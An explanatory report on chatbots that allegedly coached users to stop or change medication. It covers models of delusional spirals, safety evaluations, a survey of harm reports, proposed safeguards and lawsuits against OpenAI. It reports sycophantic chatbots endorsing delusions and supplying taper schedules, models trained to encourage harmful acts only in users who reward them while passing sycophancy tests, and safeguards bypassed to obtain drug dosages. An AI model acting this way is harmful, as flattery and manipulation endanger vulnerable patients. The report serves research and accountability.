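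The simulated user calculates ideally, but she hears only from the chatbot, which responds only to her latest opinion and has no tendency to repeat itself. The simulation's numbers are also arbitrary, so it shows that a spiral can happen to a careful reasoner, but not how often it happens to real people.

### Influence in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for mutual influence in the logs of the 19 people whom Moore's team had studied. Using labels that marked which messages endorsed a delusion, they estimated how much a delusional message raised the chance of later ones from the same speaker or the other:

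log-odds of a delusional message = speaker's baseline + influence of the user's earlier messages + influence of the chatbot's earlier messages

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each delusional message adds to the influence, which fades by the same proportion each turn.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
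| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect mostly faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted somewhat longer. The largest effect on average was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which Mehta and colleagues compare to a flywheel. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues leaves this effect out. If ChatGPT behaved this way with Wan, explaining one symptom as progress would have made it more likely to explain the next one the same way, even if she had stopped suggesting it.

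The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user, but this is evidence of prediction over time, which is weaker than evidence of cause. Some of the chatbot's apparent influence on its own later messages may also be due to conversations staying on one subject. The labels describe what people typed and don't measure how firmly they believed it. Mehta and colleagues considered it unethical to induce such episodes deliberately, so an experiment that could establish cause may never be run.

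### What a body would add to the models

Neither model includes sleep, drugs or illness. In the work by Mehta and colleagues, influence fades with each turn of the conversation, not each hour, so two messages a minute apart count the same as two separated by a night's sleep. These omissions could exaggerate the chatbot's influence. If a man has been awake for two days, his messages may become more delusional for that reason alone, and the chatbot will mirror them. Its earlier replies would then predict his later messages partly because both followed from his lack of sleep.

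If the simulated user had a body, it would give her a second source of evidence, which might protect her. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure she is recovering, and then has a spell of confusion. How this changes her belief depends on what she thinks confusion means.

| How she understands confusion | Her belief in recovery afterwards |
|---|---|
| Three times likelier if she still needs the drug | 57% |
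| Equally likely either way | 80% |
| Twice as likely if she is recovering | 89% |

These invented numbers illustrate that a chatbot can stop her from treating a symptom as a warning without denying that she has it, if it convinces her that recovery feels like this too. If it convinces her that confusion is a sign of progress, as Wan's parents allege according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Helped Woman Quit Seizure Medication in 25 Days*, each new symptom makes her surer of the plan.

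In the model, impaired judgement would separately change how much weight she gives each reply. If exhaustion led her to double her odds after every supportive reply instead of multiplying them by 1.5, she would reach 99 per cent with a lead of seven replies instead of twelve. No study has measured such a change with chatbots. The ketamine research suggests that she might give more weight to reassuring replies and less to alarming ones, or that she would not hold any belief for long.

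Changes in the user's body would also change the facts during the conversation. In the simulation, the facts stay the same whatever the user believes, but Wan's danger grew as her dose fell. Her dose fell on a schedule, so the danger could increase without her symptoms prompting bolder advice, as long as ChatGPT's reassurance kept her from stopping the taper. Reports say the plan later sped up but don't connect this with her symptoms.

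### An effect is not an aim

Advice that leads someone to lose sleep or go without medicine might make them easier to persuade, even if nobody intended that. Chandra and colleagues note that their simulated chatbot has no "goal" of convincing the user of anything. It supports whatever she has just suggested, and the repeated support makes her falsely certain. Making users easier to persuade would be an aim only if the chatbot or somebody at the company chose the advice for that reason.

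No public evidence shows an aim to make people ill so that they will agree, and ChatGPT's confession to Torres isn't evidence of one. Rosenthal's lawyers allege that OpenAI designed the product to keep people talking. Even if they are right, that is a different aim, though a company pursuing it could make people ill and more likely to agree without intending to.

The closest evidence comes from experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which chatbots learned to give harmful encouragement only to the simulated users who would reward it. Those users were susceptible from the start, and the chatbots did not learn to make anyone more susceptible. Training could in principle produce that too. If people who slept less or stopped their medicines gave higher ratings or came back more often, training on their behaviour would favour the advice that led them to sleep less or stop, whether or not anyone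 at the company noticed. Nobody has reported finding this in a real product.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot aims to weaken users' doubts by presenting it with pairs of invented users who differ only in how much they doubt what it tells them. If it advised the doubters more often to skip sleep or take a dissociative drug, across many unrelated topics, such an aim would become a serious possibility. The published record fits simpler explanations. The advice to Torres followed from the story of escape, and the chatbot occasionally told Wan to trust her doctors, which would be unlikely if it aimed to keep her away from them.

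## How often chatbots give such advice when tested

Researchers can count how often chatbots give such advice in tests, because they choose what each imagined user asks and keep every reply. The percentage depends heavily on how they design the test.

### How a test is built

Tests differ in where the user's messages come from. In a scripted test, somebody writes them all in advance, so every chatbot gets the same messages, but the messages can't be adjusted to its replies. If the chatbot refuses to help in its fifth reply, the user's sixth message still reads as though it had not refused. In a simulated test, a second language model plays the user from a description of their illness, mood and wishes, and responds to whatever the chatbot writes. This is closer to how Wan pressed ChatGPT with follow-up questions, but each chatbot then has a different conversation. Testers can also replay a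 real conversation up to some point and ask a new model for the next reply.

A test may use one message or many. Single-message tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can overstate how well a model performs. Mock and Parham (2026), in *Child AI Safety*, cite tests in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled explicit single messages better than longer conversations with teenagers. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, ran those tests. It also found that companies had greatly improved their chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts, but that the chatbots still missed warning signs of other conditions, including mania and psychosis.

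Tests may score chatbot replies by counting harmful content or recommended content. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether replies to anxious or depressed teenagers contain what clinical guidelines recommend. A reply could score well on this tool and still include a dangerous sentence about a drug.

Finally, somebody has to apply the rule. Clinicians are the obvious judges, but a large test produces more replies than they can read, so researchers often use another language model and check a sample of its verdicts against people's. Its mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare:

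share flagged = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

If 2 per cent of replies urge the user to stop a drug, and the judge flags 80 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest, it will flag 6.5 per cent of all replies. That is more than three times the true share, and three quarters of the flags will be wrong.

Some tests show only that a failure is possible. Northeastern Global News' *For most mental health conditions AI remains a liability research finds* reports that, with very little prompting, researchers got eight popular chatbots to give detailed dosage information on illicit substances and ways to hide postpartum depression from doctors. The chatbots did so even for a fictional minor. Because the researchers were looking for a way past the safeguards, the test doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would get the same answers.

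### One reply, several rates

In an invented test, a simulated 16-year-old writes that her antidepressant makes her feel flat and that she wants to stop taking it before her exams. The chatbot replies, "That sounds hard, and wanting to stop makes sense. Talk to your doctor first. If you decide to go ahead, I can help you plan it." The table shows the results of applying five scoring rules to this reply, and then to a hundred invented replies to the same message.

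| A reply fails if it does this | Does the sample reply fail? | Failures among 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions stopping as an option, or goes further | Yes | 60 |
| Approves of stopping, or goes further | Yes | 30 |
| Supplies a plan, or goes further | No | 8 |
| Approves or goes further, without mentioning a doctor | No | 5 |
| Instructs her to stop | No | 2 |

Depending on the scoring rule, the failure rate could accurately be reported as 60 per cent or 2 per cent. None of the rules determines whether the advice was dangerous, which depends on why the user takes the drug, how long they have taken it and whether they have been suicidal.

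The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* describes a test of five chatbots on health questions. The researchers judged about half of the answers "problematic", the figure in the headline, but fewer than a fifth "highly problematic".

The rate also depends on whether the tester counts replies or conversations. If 3 per cent of replies fail and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in twelve replies is:

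1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 31%

A chatbot that fails in 3 per cent of its replies could fail in a much larger share of its conversations. That share would be lower than if failures were independent, because a chatbot that has approved of a plan is likely to approve again, so failures tend to cluster.

### Vals AI's simulated teenagers

The most relevant percentage comes from a secondary account of a test by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. The test covered 17 chatbots in more than 30,000 simulated conversations with teenagers, according to that account. Medication came up in more than 5,500 conversations, and in 22 per cent of those the chatbot made a decision about a drug, a dose or stopping medication. That is about 1,200 conversations, or 4 per cent of the whole test.

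Those 1,200 decisions were not necessarily dangerous. They could include telling a girl to keep taking her antidepressant until she has seen her doctor, or telling a boy who has already taken his tablet not to take another, and both may be right. The 22 per cent figure does not measure how many decisions were dangerous. If clinicians judged one in twenty dangerous, the dangerous ones would make up about 1 per cent of the conversations about medication, and if they judged half dangerous, the figure would be 11 per cent.

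It probably measures how often a chatbot takes over a doctor's role. When Mock and Parham announced the company's work on young people in August 2026, they listed "models acting like doctors" as one of its three subjects. Such a measure could count good advice and miss harmful advice. ChatGPT's schedules for Wan would certainly count, because they were decisions about a dose. Its alleged agreement that the woman with schizophrenia didn't have the illness might not, because it concerned her diagnosis and left the decision about her medicine to her.

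The announcement doesn't include the 22 per cent figure. Mock and Parham write that Vals AI was sharing its detailed findings with policymakers first and planned to publish more on its methods later. They say some failures began with ordinary requests for drug education or help interpreting symptoms. The chatbots then answered questions about diagnosis and treatment with more confidence and detail than they should have. Wan's conversation about her antidepressant began in much the same way.

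TecnoAndroid's *Chatbot IA e salute mentale dei ragazzi* covers a smaller Vals AI test, with 72 simulated conversations for each of nine chatbots. ChatGPT failed at least one critical safety check in almost 14 per cent of its conversations (about 10), Claude in 17 per cent (about 12), Gemini in 32 per cent (about 23) and Meta's Muse Spark in 9.7 per cent (about 7). The two-conversation difference between ChatGPT and Claude is far too small to rank them, though Gemini's result stands out.

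The article also claims that 27.5 per cent of interactions went wrong at the first reply and up to 62 per cent later. But it quotes the researchers as saying that chatbots made a safety error in almost 30 per cent of conversations, mostly near the end, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. More likely, 27.5 per cent of conversations contained an error and 62 per cent of the errors came late. In the examples given, chatbots made a diagnosis or sided with a teenager who was refusing help in a crisis, and none of the examples involves a chatbot changing a prescription.

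When the testers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager, the rate of critical errors fell from 31.1 to 11.5 per cent. The chatbots could evidently be more cautious than they were when they had to infer the user's age. Testers could run a similar comparison for medication advice by asking about stopping a drug with and without saying that the user has epilepsy.

### Tests with deluded users

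*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on simulated users who are losing touch with reality, as Torres was. In each of its eight scenarios, a lonely or curious user gradually becomes deluded over twelve messages and finally asks for help with something harmful. Each scenario has an explicit version, in which the user states the belief and intention openly, and an implicit one, in which the requests sound harmless. In one implicit version, a user who believes that numbers and sounds are sending him signals asks which tall buildings in London are open to the public. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave him a list. A question about how long a drug stays in the blood could sound just as harmless.

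Eight models responded to both versions of every scenario. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for confirming the delusion and one for helping with the harm. It also noted whether the reply suggested outside help. The average score for helping with the harm was 0.69, which could mean either that about a third of the replies complied fully or that about two thirds complied in part. The paper reports no check of the scores against human judges.

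The comparison between versions is more informative because the same judge scored both. The average score for helping with harm was 0.56 in the explicit versions and 0.82 in the implicit ones. The chatbots suggested outside help in about three of six possible replies when the danger was explicit, and in one or two when it was implicit.

One scenario, "The Medical Awakening", may involve medicines directly. Au Yeung and colleagues label its potential harm as self-harm and medical neglect but don't print the script in the paper, so it is unclear whether the imagined patient stops a drug. In the implicit version, the eight models averaged about 0.73 for helping with harm, slightly better than their average across all the implicit scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best overall results of the eight, but it gave some harmful help in this version. Its average for helping with harm was so low that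 it can't have done so in any of its other 15 conversations. A single conversation could be a fluke, but it suggests that a model that resists other kinds of harmful request can still help with a medical one.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated each of their 30 users twice, once with a delusion and once with the same distress but no delusion, to help tell whether the delusion made the replies worse or the model simply handled distress badly. They simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models. People also scored a sample of the replies, and their safety scores agreed well with the model judge's.

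When the users were distressed but not deluded, every model confirmed a false belief in fewer than 6 per cent of turns. When they were deluded, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still did so in fewer than 5 per cent of turns, but Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 per cent and three smaller models in 53 to 61 per cent. The weaker models were also much less likely to suggest outside help when users were deluded, although they still recognised the distress about as often.

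Controls can also reveal influences that cannot be seen in any single reply. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes a study in which 12 models chose a given drug in 35 per cent of answers without an advertisement for it and in 48 per cent after seeing one. The individual answers often looked reasonable. The study did not test advice about stopping medication, but a tester could use the same method to find out whether models change their advice when a user clearly wants to stop.

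### Real conversations, replayed

*DelusionEval* tests models on real chatbot conversations of people who came to psychological harm. Its main version uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people. For each message the person wrote, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and generates a reply. The researchers score that reply but don't add it to the conversation, so the person's next message still follows what the original chatbot wrote.

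| Kind of reply | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, asked again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a false belief | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Claims of a personal bond with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Help with harming oneself or others | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers asked it again. They had picked these excerpts because they contained bad replies, so new replies from the same model were bound to be less bad on average, even though the model hadn't improved. Press reports and lawsuits also focus on cases with bad replies. If somebody gave GPT-4o Wan's questions again, it would probably produce some better answers than the ones she received, but this would not show that hers were rare.

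GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions and related ideas far more often in *DelusionEval* than GPT-5.5 did in the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues. The models and scoring differ, but the conversation histories probably matter too. In the simulations, GPT-5.5 was building on its own earlier replies, which had mostly been cautious. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 continued a conversation in which another chatbot had already gone along with the delusion. GPT-5.5's lower rate is a better guide to what happens when someone starts a new conversation with a new model, while GPT-5.4's higher rate is a better guide to what happens when someone continues an old conversation after the company has changed the model.

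A longer history sometimes had a large effect. In one comparison, a model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of replies to users with suicidal thoughts, and in 41.1 per cent when the researchers added another 350 earlier messages to the excerpt.

None of these tests gives a rate for advice about medicines. The 16 behaviours in *DelusionEval* come from the chat-log study's labels, none of which concerns drugs. Aquilina and colleagues took their three safety scores from *The Psychogenic Machine*, so both tests would count advice to stop a drug only as one kind of harm among many. According to Aquilina and colleagues, a study by Shen and others, published in JAMA Psychiatry in 2026, found that chatbots were far more likely to respond inappropriately to delusional messages, but that also concerns delusion in general. In August 2026, Weilnhammer and others published in Nature Medicine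 a clinically validated way of auditing chatbots that might allow a narrower test. Nicholls and colleagues did include a message from a man who had decided to stop his mood stabilisers, but one message isn't enough to calculate a rate.

### The 185 reports at King's College London

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) used reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew, whereas tests use invented users or a few selected real ones. The Human Line Project, the support group that also supplied logs for the chat-log study, collected the reports through an online form from August 2025 to February 2026. After discarding duplicates and reports with too little detail, the researchers at King's College London had 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. About two thirds concerned ChatGPT.

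Pairs of clinicians read each account and marked a long list of features as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. They found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of these the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the belief. A hospital admission appeared in 39 accounts and a death by suicide in four. The clinicians agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52), perhaps because it was often unclear from short accounts how firmly the person held the belief.

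Medication is not on the list of features, and the form for relatives and friends doesn't ask about it. The closest feature is whether the chatbot encouraged harm, which the clinicians marked as present in 21 accounts. Some of these could involve a drug, but the published figures don't separate them. Twenty of the 21 came from users themselves, perhaps because relatives seldom see the messages. If Wan's father had reported her case to this survey, his account might have mentioned only a death and a period of isolation, not the advice she received.

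People's reports also depend on the questions on the form. The form for relatives includes a direct question about whether the person withdrew from others, and 84 per cent of relatives' accounts mention isolation, compared with 31 per cent of users' own accounts. Relatives may notice withdrawal more readily, or they may have mentioned it only because they were asked. A direct question about medicines might have brought out cases that nobody thought to mention.

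The reports cannot be used to estimate prevalence, because they come from people who found a support group for those harmed by AI and decided to write to it. People whom a chatbot had helped, or who had ignored its advice, had no reason to fill in the form. Dividing 185 by the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users that Morrin and colleagues cite would produce a tiny and meaningless number. They offer their findings as a preliminary signal and stress that a harm missing from the reports may still have occurred.

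Most of the 86 accounts that date the harm place it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released its excessively sycophantic update and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. But the survey form opened in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent harm. The same person could also have sent a report to this survey and a chat log to the other study, whose logs *DelusionEval* reuses. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their data were known to be independent.

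### The missing count

A count of injuries would need several quantities at once:

people harmed = people who ask × share advised to change a drug × share who act on it × share harmed by the change

Tests measure only the share of users who get such advice, and researchers invented or selected those users. Surveys give some idea of who asks. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 29, of whom 32 per cent had asked a chatbot about drug use or drinking, mostly about the risks. The researchers were concerned about misinformation, but somebody who asks about a risk may be trying to avoid it, and the survey didn't count how many people changed what they took.

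This evidence leaves the number of people who stop a drug because of ChatGPT very uncertain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 300,000 people a week ask ChatGPT about stopping a drug, a tiny share of those who ask it about health. If ChatGPT approves in 2 per cent of cases and one person in a hundred acts on its approval, 60 people a week stop a drug because of it. If it approves in 20 per cent of cases and one in ten acts, 6,000 do. Nothing published rules out either figure, and some of those people would be better off without the drug.

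The same calculation can be used to estimate how many abrupt stops ChatGPT prevents. If it tells everyone else to see a doctor first, and one in a hundred of them would otherwise have stopped abruptly, it prevents between 2,400 and 2,940 abrupt stops a week. That could be many times the number it causes or less than half of it. A chatbot might also spot a dangerous drug interaction, or help a patient describe a side effect so that the doctor changes the prescription.

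User satisfaction is a poor measure of how often chatbots give such advice. *For better or worse, young people are turning to AI chatbots* (Hetter, 2026) discusses a survey in which more than 91 per cent of the young people who had asked chatbots for emotional support found the advice at least somewhat helpful. The physician Leana Wen told Hetter that this shows they liked the replies, not that their health improved. Wan, too, seems to have been satisfied with the advice about her antidepressant.

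KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* points out that only AI laboratories can see how children use chatbots, and the same is largely true of adults. But the companies' logs don't show whether a user then took the medicine. To find out, a researcher would have to link consenting users' chats to their pharmacy and hospital records, and include users who asked about stopping but stayed on the drug. The comparison would still need care, because people who ask a chatbot about stopping a medicine are more likely than others to want to stop it already.

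## What could prevent it, and who is held responsible

A company can act against bad drug advice during training, during a reply, or over a whole conversation, and it can also withdraw the model. No single measure would have covered all six main cases, because the advice went wrong in different ways.

Training against sycophancy would have helped most where a user announced a wish and ChatGPT endorsed it, as it allegedly did with Rosenthal. It might also have made ChatGPT slower to agree that Torres was trapped in a simulation. It would have done little for the bromide patient if he only asked what can replace chloride. Some newer models do much better than GPT-4o in tests with deluded users, which suggests that companies can reduce the problem. But in experiments, Williams and colleagues produced a model that passed the usual sycophancy tests and still encouraged the few users who rewarded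 it. Training can also go too far, and a model that is too quick to disagree might urge a patient to stay on a drug that is harming him.

In the bromide case, it would have been better for the chatbot to ask what the information was for. Spivey, in *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, warns that the "context-blind accuracy" of chatbots can mislead patients, a phrase that fits a correct chemistry answer to a question about food. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, reports that he put the man's question to four chatbots and none made the same mistake. The trial was informal, and the case had been in the news for more than a year, so the models may have learned about bromide in particular. A harder test would use an obscure substance with the same problem.

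A question about purpose wouldn't have stopped Wan, who had a plausible answer about job interviews. For a prescribed drug, more useful questions are what the drug is for, what happened when the user last missed a dose, and whether the prescriber knows about the plan. The chatbot has to ask these before it supplies a schedule, and it has to adjust what it writes to the answers.

### Reading the whole conversation

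The messages in a conversation about a dangerous taper can each look fairly ordinary. In Mint's account of Wan's case, the signs included the schedules, the hidden plan, the refused blood test and symptoms like those of her past seizures. A separate program could read the whole conversation and consider such signs together.

Suppose that one in a thousand users who ask about a medicine is stopping an essential drug without supervision. The program starts with odds of 1 to 999 that a given user is doing this. For each sign it finds, it multiplies the odds by how many times more common that sign is among these users than among the others.

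| Signs so far | Chance that the user is stopping an essential drug alone |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Asks for a schedule down to zero (20 times likelier) | 2% |
| Also asks how to hide it from the doctor (30 times likelier) | 38% |
| Also describes symptoms like those of the old illness (5 times likelier) | 75% |

The numbers are invented, and the last figures are too high because real signs overlap. But the example still shows why a program that judges one message at a time would either miss such a user or raise many false alarms.

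OpenAI seems to have had a system for detecting suicide risk. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint over Adam Raine's death, which says that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The number flagged each week allegedly rose from two or three to more than twenty. If this is right, the system detected the risk but no effective response followed. A drug change is also harder to classify than a suicide plan, because a patient tapering on a neurologist's orders might describe many of the same things as one who is stopping without medical advice.

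Once a conversation is flagged, the chatbot could stop supplying dose schedules, explain which symptoms need urgent help and offer to write to the prescriber. A human reviewer might catch more, but would have to read private conversations about health. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that mainstream chatbots fall outside the privacy rules that bind medical providers. Users who knew that strangers might read their messages could also leave out the most important facts.

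### Sending the user to a doctor

Referring Wan to her prescriber in January would have been enough only if ChatGPT had stuck to that advice. When she later reported confusion and lost time, she needed urgent advice from someone who could examine her.

Chatbots don't reliably recognise when a person needs urgent care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its service for medical questions, in January 2026. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* describes a test of the service, led by Ashwin Ramaswamy, that used invented patients in scenarios written by clinicians. According to Natural Awakenings Tucson's *Potential Risks of Using Chatbots for Medical Advice* (2026), the researchers evaluated 960 recommendations and found that 48 per cent of responses to emergencies failed to recommend urgent or immediate attention, while 35 per cent of responses to non-urgent cases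 recommended more care than necessary.

If such a service were more cautious, it would miss fewer emergencies, but it would also send more people to hospital unnecessarily unless it got better at telling the cases apart. People who repeatedly make unnecessary trips may ignore the next warning. Referring users to a doctor also works only if they have one and trust them. Wan had a neurologist, but ChatGPT had told her that doctors' recommendations came from fear of risk.

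### Memory, breaks and the end of GPT-4o

Limits on memory could stop a chatbot's old advice from shaping its new advice. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory feature, introduced in 2024, was on by default. Deleting everything would be a poor solution, since a chatbot that has no record of a user's epilepsy can't warn her about its risks. A better design might keep checked facts, such as the diagnosis, the drug and the prescribed dose, and discard the chatbot's earlier advice about them.

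A limit on session length would have interrupted Torres, who talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day, and might have let him sleep. It would have helped Wan less, because ChatGPT went from suggesting a physician to praising her independence within hours. Users can also wait for the break to end or open another chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested whether a forced break changes what people do with their medicines.

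OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan's death, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). If OpenAI had removed it a month or two earlier, a different model would have answered her questions about lamotrigine. That might have saved her, because GPT-4o did badly in comparisons with some later models. But a newer model isn't necessarily safer. GPT-5 helped the imaginary Lee collect evidence that he was living in a simulation. A new model can also continue a conversation that began with an old one, and a user can still follow a schedule they copied down before the old model was removed.

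In a lawsuit, Scott Winters asks the court to order the permanent destruction of GPT-4o or to bar OpenAI from offering it to anyone. Destruction would protect future users, but researchers could no longer resend the messages from these cases to GPT-4o to see how often it gives the same advice. Keeping a sealed copy for courts and researchers would allow such tests.

### Why a disclaimer does little once there is a plan

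Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, had bowel and prostate conditions and was frustrated with doctors he felt had dismissed his symptoms. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, which a legal advocacy group helped bring on his behalf, says he started using GPT-4o in June 2024. That October he asked about numbness in his thigh, and ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was giving him a dosing schedule for supplements. In June, after he began having dizzy spells, it allegedly told him when to take a sedating antihistamine and approved of his combining two antidepressants, with little warning about side effects.

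His lawyers include a graph of how often ChatGPT's replies contained a disclaimer, and say that the disclaimers disappeared as he used it more. The lawyers chose what to count, but the court can check the graph against the log.

The product also carried a permanent label: "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." The label appears beside every reply, good or bad, so it doesn't help the user judge a particular one. A user who receives a plan for what to take and when can't tell from the label which line to doubt.

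Users may also check the chatbot's advice with the chatbot itself. Winters noticed that ChatGPT had first discouraged medication and then recommended it, and he challenged it. It replied that his nervous system had needed to settle before drugs could help. Wan raised her worries with ChatGPT at least 158 times. Both roughly followed the label's instructions, but they checked the plan with the chatbot that had produced it.

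EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* recommends keeping disclaimers visible throughout health conversations. That would do no harm, but the rest of a reply can undermine a disclaimer. ChatGPT told Winters that certain medicines could help "with a skilled provider", then that he could probably recover without any, and that he was already doing 90 per cent of what a specialist clinic would recommend. A warning tied to a specific event would probably work better. For example, a chatbot could tell a patient with epilepsy to get medical help the same day if she cannot account for a stretch of time.

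### Refusing, or helping under supervision

Wan's parents argue that ChatGPT should never have discussed her dose. According to IBTimes UK, their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. Users can't override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The complaint states, "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed."

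The comparison shows that OpenAI can set firm rules when it chooses to, but medical advice is harder to block than copyrighted text. A program can check a reply against a known song or article, but it can't as easily tell whether a reply explains a side effect or encourages someone to stop a drug. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told CBS News that a chatbot will "eventually acquiesce" if a user keeps steering it toward medical advice. A persistent user would find it harder to get around a separate program that blocks certain replies than the model's own training, but that program would also block more harmless replies.

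Refusals are currently rare. In the test of five chatbots that The Spokesman-Review describes, only Meta AI refused any questions, and it refused two. The Winters suit seeks refusals on treatment and diagnosis that nobody can bypass, and an automatic end to any ChatGPT conversation in which a user needs immediate medical help. The second demand could backfire. Winters once lay on the floor, too dizzy to stand, and asked ChatGPT how to get back to his chair. ChatGPT should have told him to call for help, and ending the conversation without doing so would have left him worse off.

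OpenAI responds that chatbots help people understand health information and prepare for appointments. DeVerna and colleagues criticize the companies but agree that chatbots have real benefits, since they can explain medical language at any hour and may be the only affordable source of advice for people without access to care.

Papercuts' *Debugging my doctor*, an unnamed patient's account, gives the strongest example of help that a ban could prevent. A psychiatrist had prescribed lurasidone, an antipsychotic, for a suspected mild form of bipolar disorder, and the patient developed severe symptoms. A second psychiatrist rejected the diagnosis and halved the dose, and the symptoms then got much worse. ChatGPT then described a method in which the reductions get smaller as the dose falls, because a given cut can have a larger effect at a low dose. It also found a study relating the dose to the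 share of dopamine receptors the drug blocks, and helped the patient draw up a plan.

The psychiatrist agreed to prescribe according to the plan, and so did a later doctor who already knew the method. A specialised pharmacy had to make up the small doses. The taper was going well but wasn't finished when the patient wrote about it, and was expected to take eight months in total. Only the patient's account is available, and some of the symptoms could have had other causes. Still, two doctors had the chance to reject the plan, and the patient couldn't have carried it out without a prescription.

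Wan's plan had no such check. She had full-strength tablets and a pill cutter, her neurologist didn't know about the plan, and the drug was treating an illness she undoubtedly had. A sensible rule might therefore let a chatbot help prepare a proposal for the prescriber but not give the patient a schedule to start alone. This rule would have prohibited the January schedules and the offer to wean Rosenthal off his mood stabiliser. It would not have stopped ChatGPT from agreeing that a woman with schizophrenia didn't have it, and users could lie about whether a doctor was involved.

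Such a rule also works only if doctors will help. The Papercuts patient had two psychiatrists but felt that neither knew how to reduce the drug safely. If a chatbot refuses to help someone in that position, they may stop the drug abruptly, as the patient says they might otherwise have done. The patient opposes two bills, New York's S7263 and New Hampshire's SB640, arguing that they would substantially limit how ordinary people can use AI to explore their health.

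### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Nelson's parents, Winters, Rosenthal and Wan's parents all filed their suits in San Francisco in 2026. They rely on overlapping legal claims.

| Claim | What the plaintiff broadly has to show | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | The design was unsafe and caused the injury, even if the company was careful | All four |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a danger and didn't warn adequately, and this caused the injury | Winters, Rosenthal |
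| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused the injury | Winters, Wan |
| Unlicensed practice of medicine | The company did what the law reserves for licensed doctors | Winters, Rosenthal, Wan |

The table lists only the claims that are clear from the published accounts, so the suits may include others. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, Nelson's lawyers also complain that ChatGPT gave advice as a medical professional would, but without a licence. They want OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent testing shows it is safe.

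No court had ruled on the allegations in Wan's case when City News Service reported it, and press reports mention no verdict in the other three cases. Wan's case is part of a coordinated group of claims about GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK.

A product defect claim requires the court to treat ChatGPT as a product. Rosenthal's lawyer, Sam Geisler, told CBS News that the law already treats it as one, but OpenAI may dispute this. He can point to a jury that found Meta and YouTube liable in March for products that led to harmful and addictive behaviour in young users, but that case concerned the design of social media, not a particular piece of advice.

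OpenAI can argue against the failure-to-warn claim that another warning would have changed nothing, because ChatGPT sometimes did warn these users and they carried on. The plaintiffs can reply that a warning about the product itself would have been different, for example that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, Business Today reported. By then Nelson had died and Winters had been in intensive care, so the statement helps Wan's parents most. The other plaintiffs need evidence that the company knew earlier.

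The Winters complaint alleges unlicensed practice under two California statutes. Section 2052 of the state's Business and Professions Code forbids practising medicine without a certificate. Section 4999.9, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids AI systems from using terms that imply a licensed human professional is providing the advice. If OpenAI broke either law and the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, the court could presume that the company was careless, and OpenAI would have to prove otherwise.

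The newer statute fits Winters's case poorly because he fell ill in July 2025, before it took effect. The complaint also argues that ChatGPT implied it was a licensed professional by sounding like one, which is a strained reading of the statute. Wan's schedule dates from after the statute took effect, but her parents would have to rely on the same reading.

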